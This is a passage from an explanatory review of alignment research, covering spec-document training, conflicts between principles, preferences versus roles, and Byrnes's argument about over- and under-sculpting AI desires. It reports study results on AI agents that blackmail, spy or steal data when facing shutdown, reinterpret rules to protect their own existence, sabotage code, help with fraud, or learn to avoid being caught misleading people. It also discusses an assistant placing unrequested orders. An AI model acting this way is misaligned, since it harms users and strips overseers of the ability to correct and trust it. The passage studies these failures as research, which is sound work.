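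They also tested the method on scenarios in which an agent learns that somebody is about to shut it down and could resort to blackmail, spying or stealing data. They compared it with *deliberative alignment*, a method from OpenAI. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* gives the average rates of harmful behaviour.

| Model | Before | Deliberative alignment | Spec documents first |
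|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |

The documents also reduced the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. They worked only if they presented the behaviour as a consequence of the value, rather than just mentioning both in the same training data. Specifications that explained their rules carried over better than bare lists. Models given only rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. Specific guidance also did better than a general instruction to behave like an ethical person.

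*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of misbehaviour in Anthropic's own models. In one of its datasets, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself. Claw Times, a news site, reports that 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of data resembling the tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. According to the summary of the study in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), good examples that explain why a response is appropriate worked better than those that only show the right action.

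In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. Li and colleagues had not tested whether their gains persist through reinforcement learning. According to a summary by ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic ran such a test, and the models that began better aligned kept their lead throughout. However, the reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, which didn't conflict with what the models had learned, so training that rewards cheating would be a harder test.

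These results are the best evidence that a specification can carry over to situations unlike its examples. What carries over depends heavily on who writes the explanation, because the cheese preferences fit both readings equally well. If the principal had given the wrong reason, it would have carried over just as widely.

Written principles can also conflict with one another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two principles. They found thousands of cases in which a spec contradicted itself or allowed several interpretations, and models from different companies prioritized the principles differently. The new methods have not removed the problem from the strongest models either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues,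 2026) describes further failures in agents, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. No study has directly compared explanations with OpenAI's practice of rewarding good traits in many fields.

### Preferences, reasons and roles

People may have no stable table of values for a specification to record. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference only ranks two options, and that people construct this ranking from their reasons and values when they need to choose. Without those reasons, the ranking gives little guidance about how they would judge something new.

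A decision can be described as three steps. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. The weighing depends on the context, and sometimes it produces no answer. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedom. If the two options had exactly equal value to them, a small payment for moving would make them choose to move. If they are still undecided after the offer, they regard the options as incomparable. No pair of numbers can represent this, because if the numbers were equal, any increase in one would make it the larger.

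Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general assistant should follow the standards of its role, meaning what a good assistant would do, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A role can guide behaviour when the user has no preference yet or has conflicting preferences.

Scalar rewards can be acceptable for narrow tasks. People who buy groceries or check homework usually know how to weigh quality against cost, or correctness against length. A reward table for programs and their bugs is about as narrow. Using such scores elsewhere is risky, because an annotator who judges how well a reply follows instructions hasn't judged whether it is good for the user overall.

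A defender of rewards might treat honesty and helpfulness as features whose weights depend on the context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as an intermediate solution that combines several narrow ones. They add that such concepts aren't simple features, because judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. This objection is strong against hand-written features but weaker against a reward model built on a language model, which can do some of that reasoning before it gives a score.

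In practice, an assistant has to do something even when two replies are incomparable, and most training methods need a number for each. But these numbers don't distinguish a tie, where either reply will do, from a hard choice, where the assistant should probably ask. Defining the assistant's role doesn't remove the difficulty either. The standards of a good assistant include both honesty and kindness, and Zhang and colleagues found contradictions in documents meant to describe that role.

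### Too much correction and too little

A system that has learned values from a reward can keep adjusting them to fit that reward or stop at some point. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that both are dangerous. He considers a future system with two learning processes, one that updates its beliefs about the world and one that updates its desires to match a reward function.

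If the second process runs too long, the desires fit the reward's mistakes as well as its intended content. For instance, when human approval is part of the reward, a capable system could learn to force people to approve. If the process stops too early, the system may keep desires that only happened to fit its first experiences. Which ones it keeps could depend on the order of training or even a random seed.

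Byrnes doubts that a good stopping point always exists, though the overoptimisation curves measured by Gao and colleagues might suggest stopping when true quality peaks. The system would have to learn the intended desire before the flawed one. But "don't be misleading" isn't obviously simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading", and the system may well learn the latter first, because people show annoyance when they catch somebody.

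Byrnes finds it more promising to block some updates and allow others. On this account, people learn compassion mainly from others who are physically present, and they don't unlearn it when nobody is there. A comparable rule would have an assistant learn values only from cases where somebody had checked the outcome, so that it could not learn from undetected errors that errors are rewarded. Byrnes offers this as a way to think about the problem, not as a full solution.

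One commenter objected that current language models already reason about unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions absorbed from human writing, and may not need human-like instincts to do it well. Byrnes replied that today's models are basically fine for that reason, but he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence on later ones. The results on spec documents support the commenter about current models, but they don't test the kind of model Byrnes expects.

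### When the old categories no longer fit

Stopping the updates causes another problem, which Byrnes considers more serious. Concepts such as "helpfulness" and "human flourishing" are bundles of associations, which can conflict in a new situation. Byrnes's example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which could count as helping the person or as overriding who they are. A person deciding whether this is flourishing would draw on their whole sense of right and wrong, because "flourishing" partly means "good". The concept therefore seems easy to extend to new cases, but a system that learned only the associations would have nothing else to draw on.

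None of the earlier remedies fully covers this. A calibrated feature adjusts a measurement that somebody has already chosen. The robot could avoid lava because somebody had included a lava penalty among the possible rewards. *Evolution and the Knightian Blind Spot of Machine Learning* argues that the field's standard methods leave out unquantifiable uncertainty, including uncertainty about entirely new kinds of situations.

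Suppose the owner of the medicines helpline from earlier upgrades the assistant so that it can place orders. A customer mentions that their blood-pressure tablets have nearly run out, and the assistant orders the correct refill without being asked. One version of the reward table might count this as a right answer, worth +1, while another might count it as spending somebody's money without permission, worth perhaps −5. The two versions agree on every outcome that the old helpline could produce, so no data from it favours either. A system like *GIFT* would match the order to the closest familiar outcome, and nobody would notice that it had made a choice.

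Stated reasons and professional roles narrow the options. An unrequested refill would look fairly harmless if the principal had written that the penalty for wrong answers exists to protect customers' health, but worse if the principal had written that customers should stay in charge of their treatment. Pharmacy norms suggest asking first, but they developed for people who serve one customer at a time, and a patient who forgets to reorder might be glad of an assistant that doesn't wait. Asking the owner might not reveal an existing preference, because the owner may never have thought about it.

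Other people's views matter besides the owner's. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that one can't call a system aligned without saying for whom, how closely and with what downsides. The firm might see the refill as a sale, while the customer sees an unwanted charge and the customer's doctor sees a prescription that needed review. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep settling such questions and give the people affected a way to contest the answers. For the helpline, somebody has to decide whether unrequested orders get their own row, what score that row should have, and how a customer can object.
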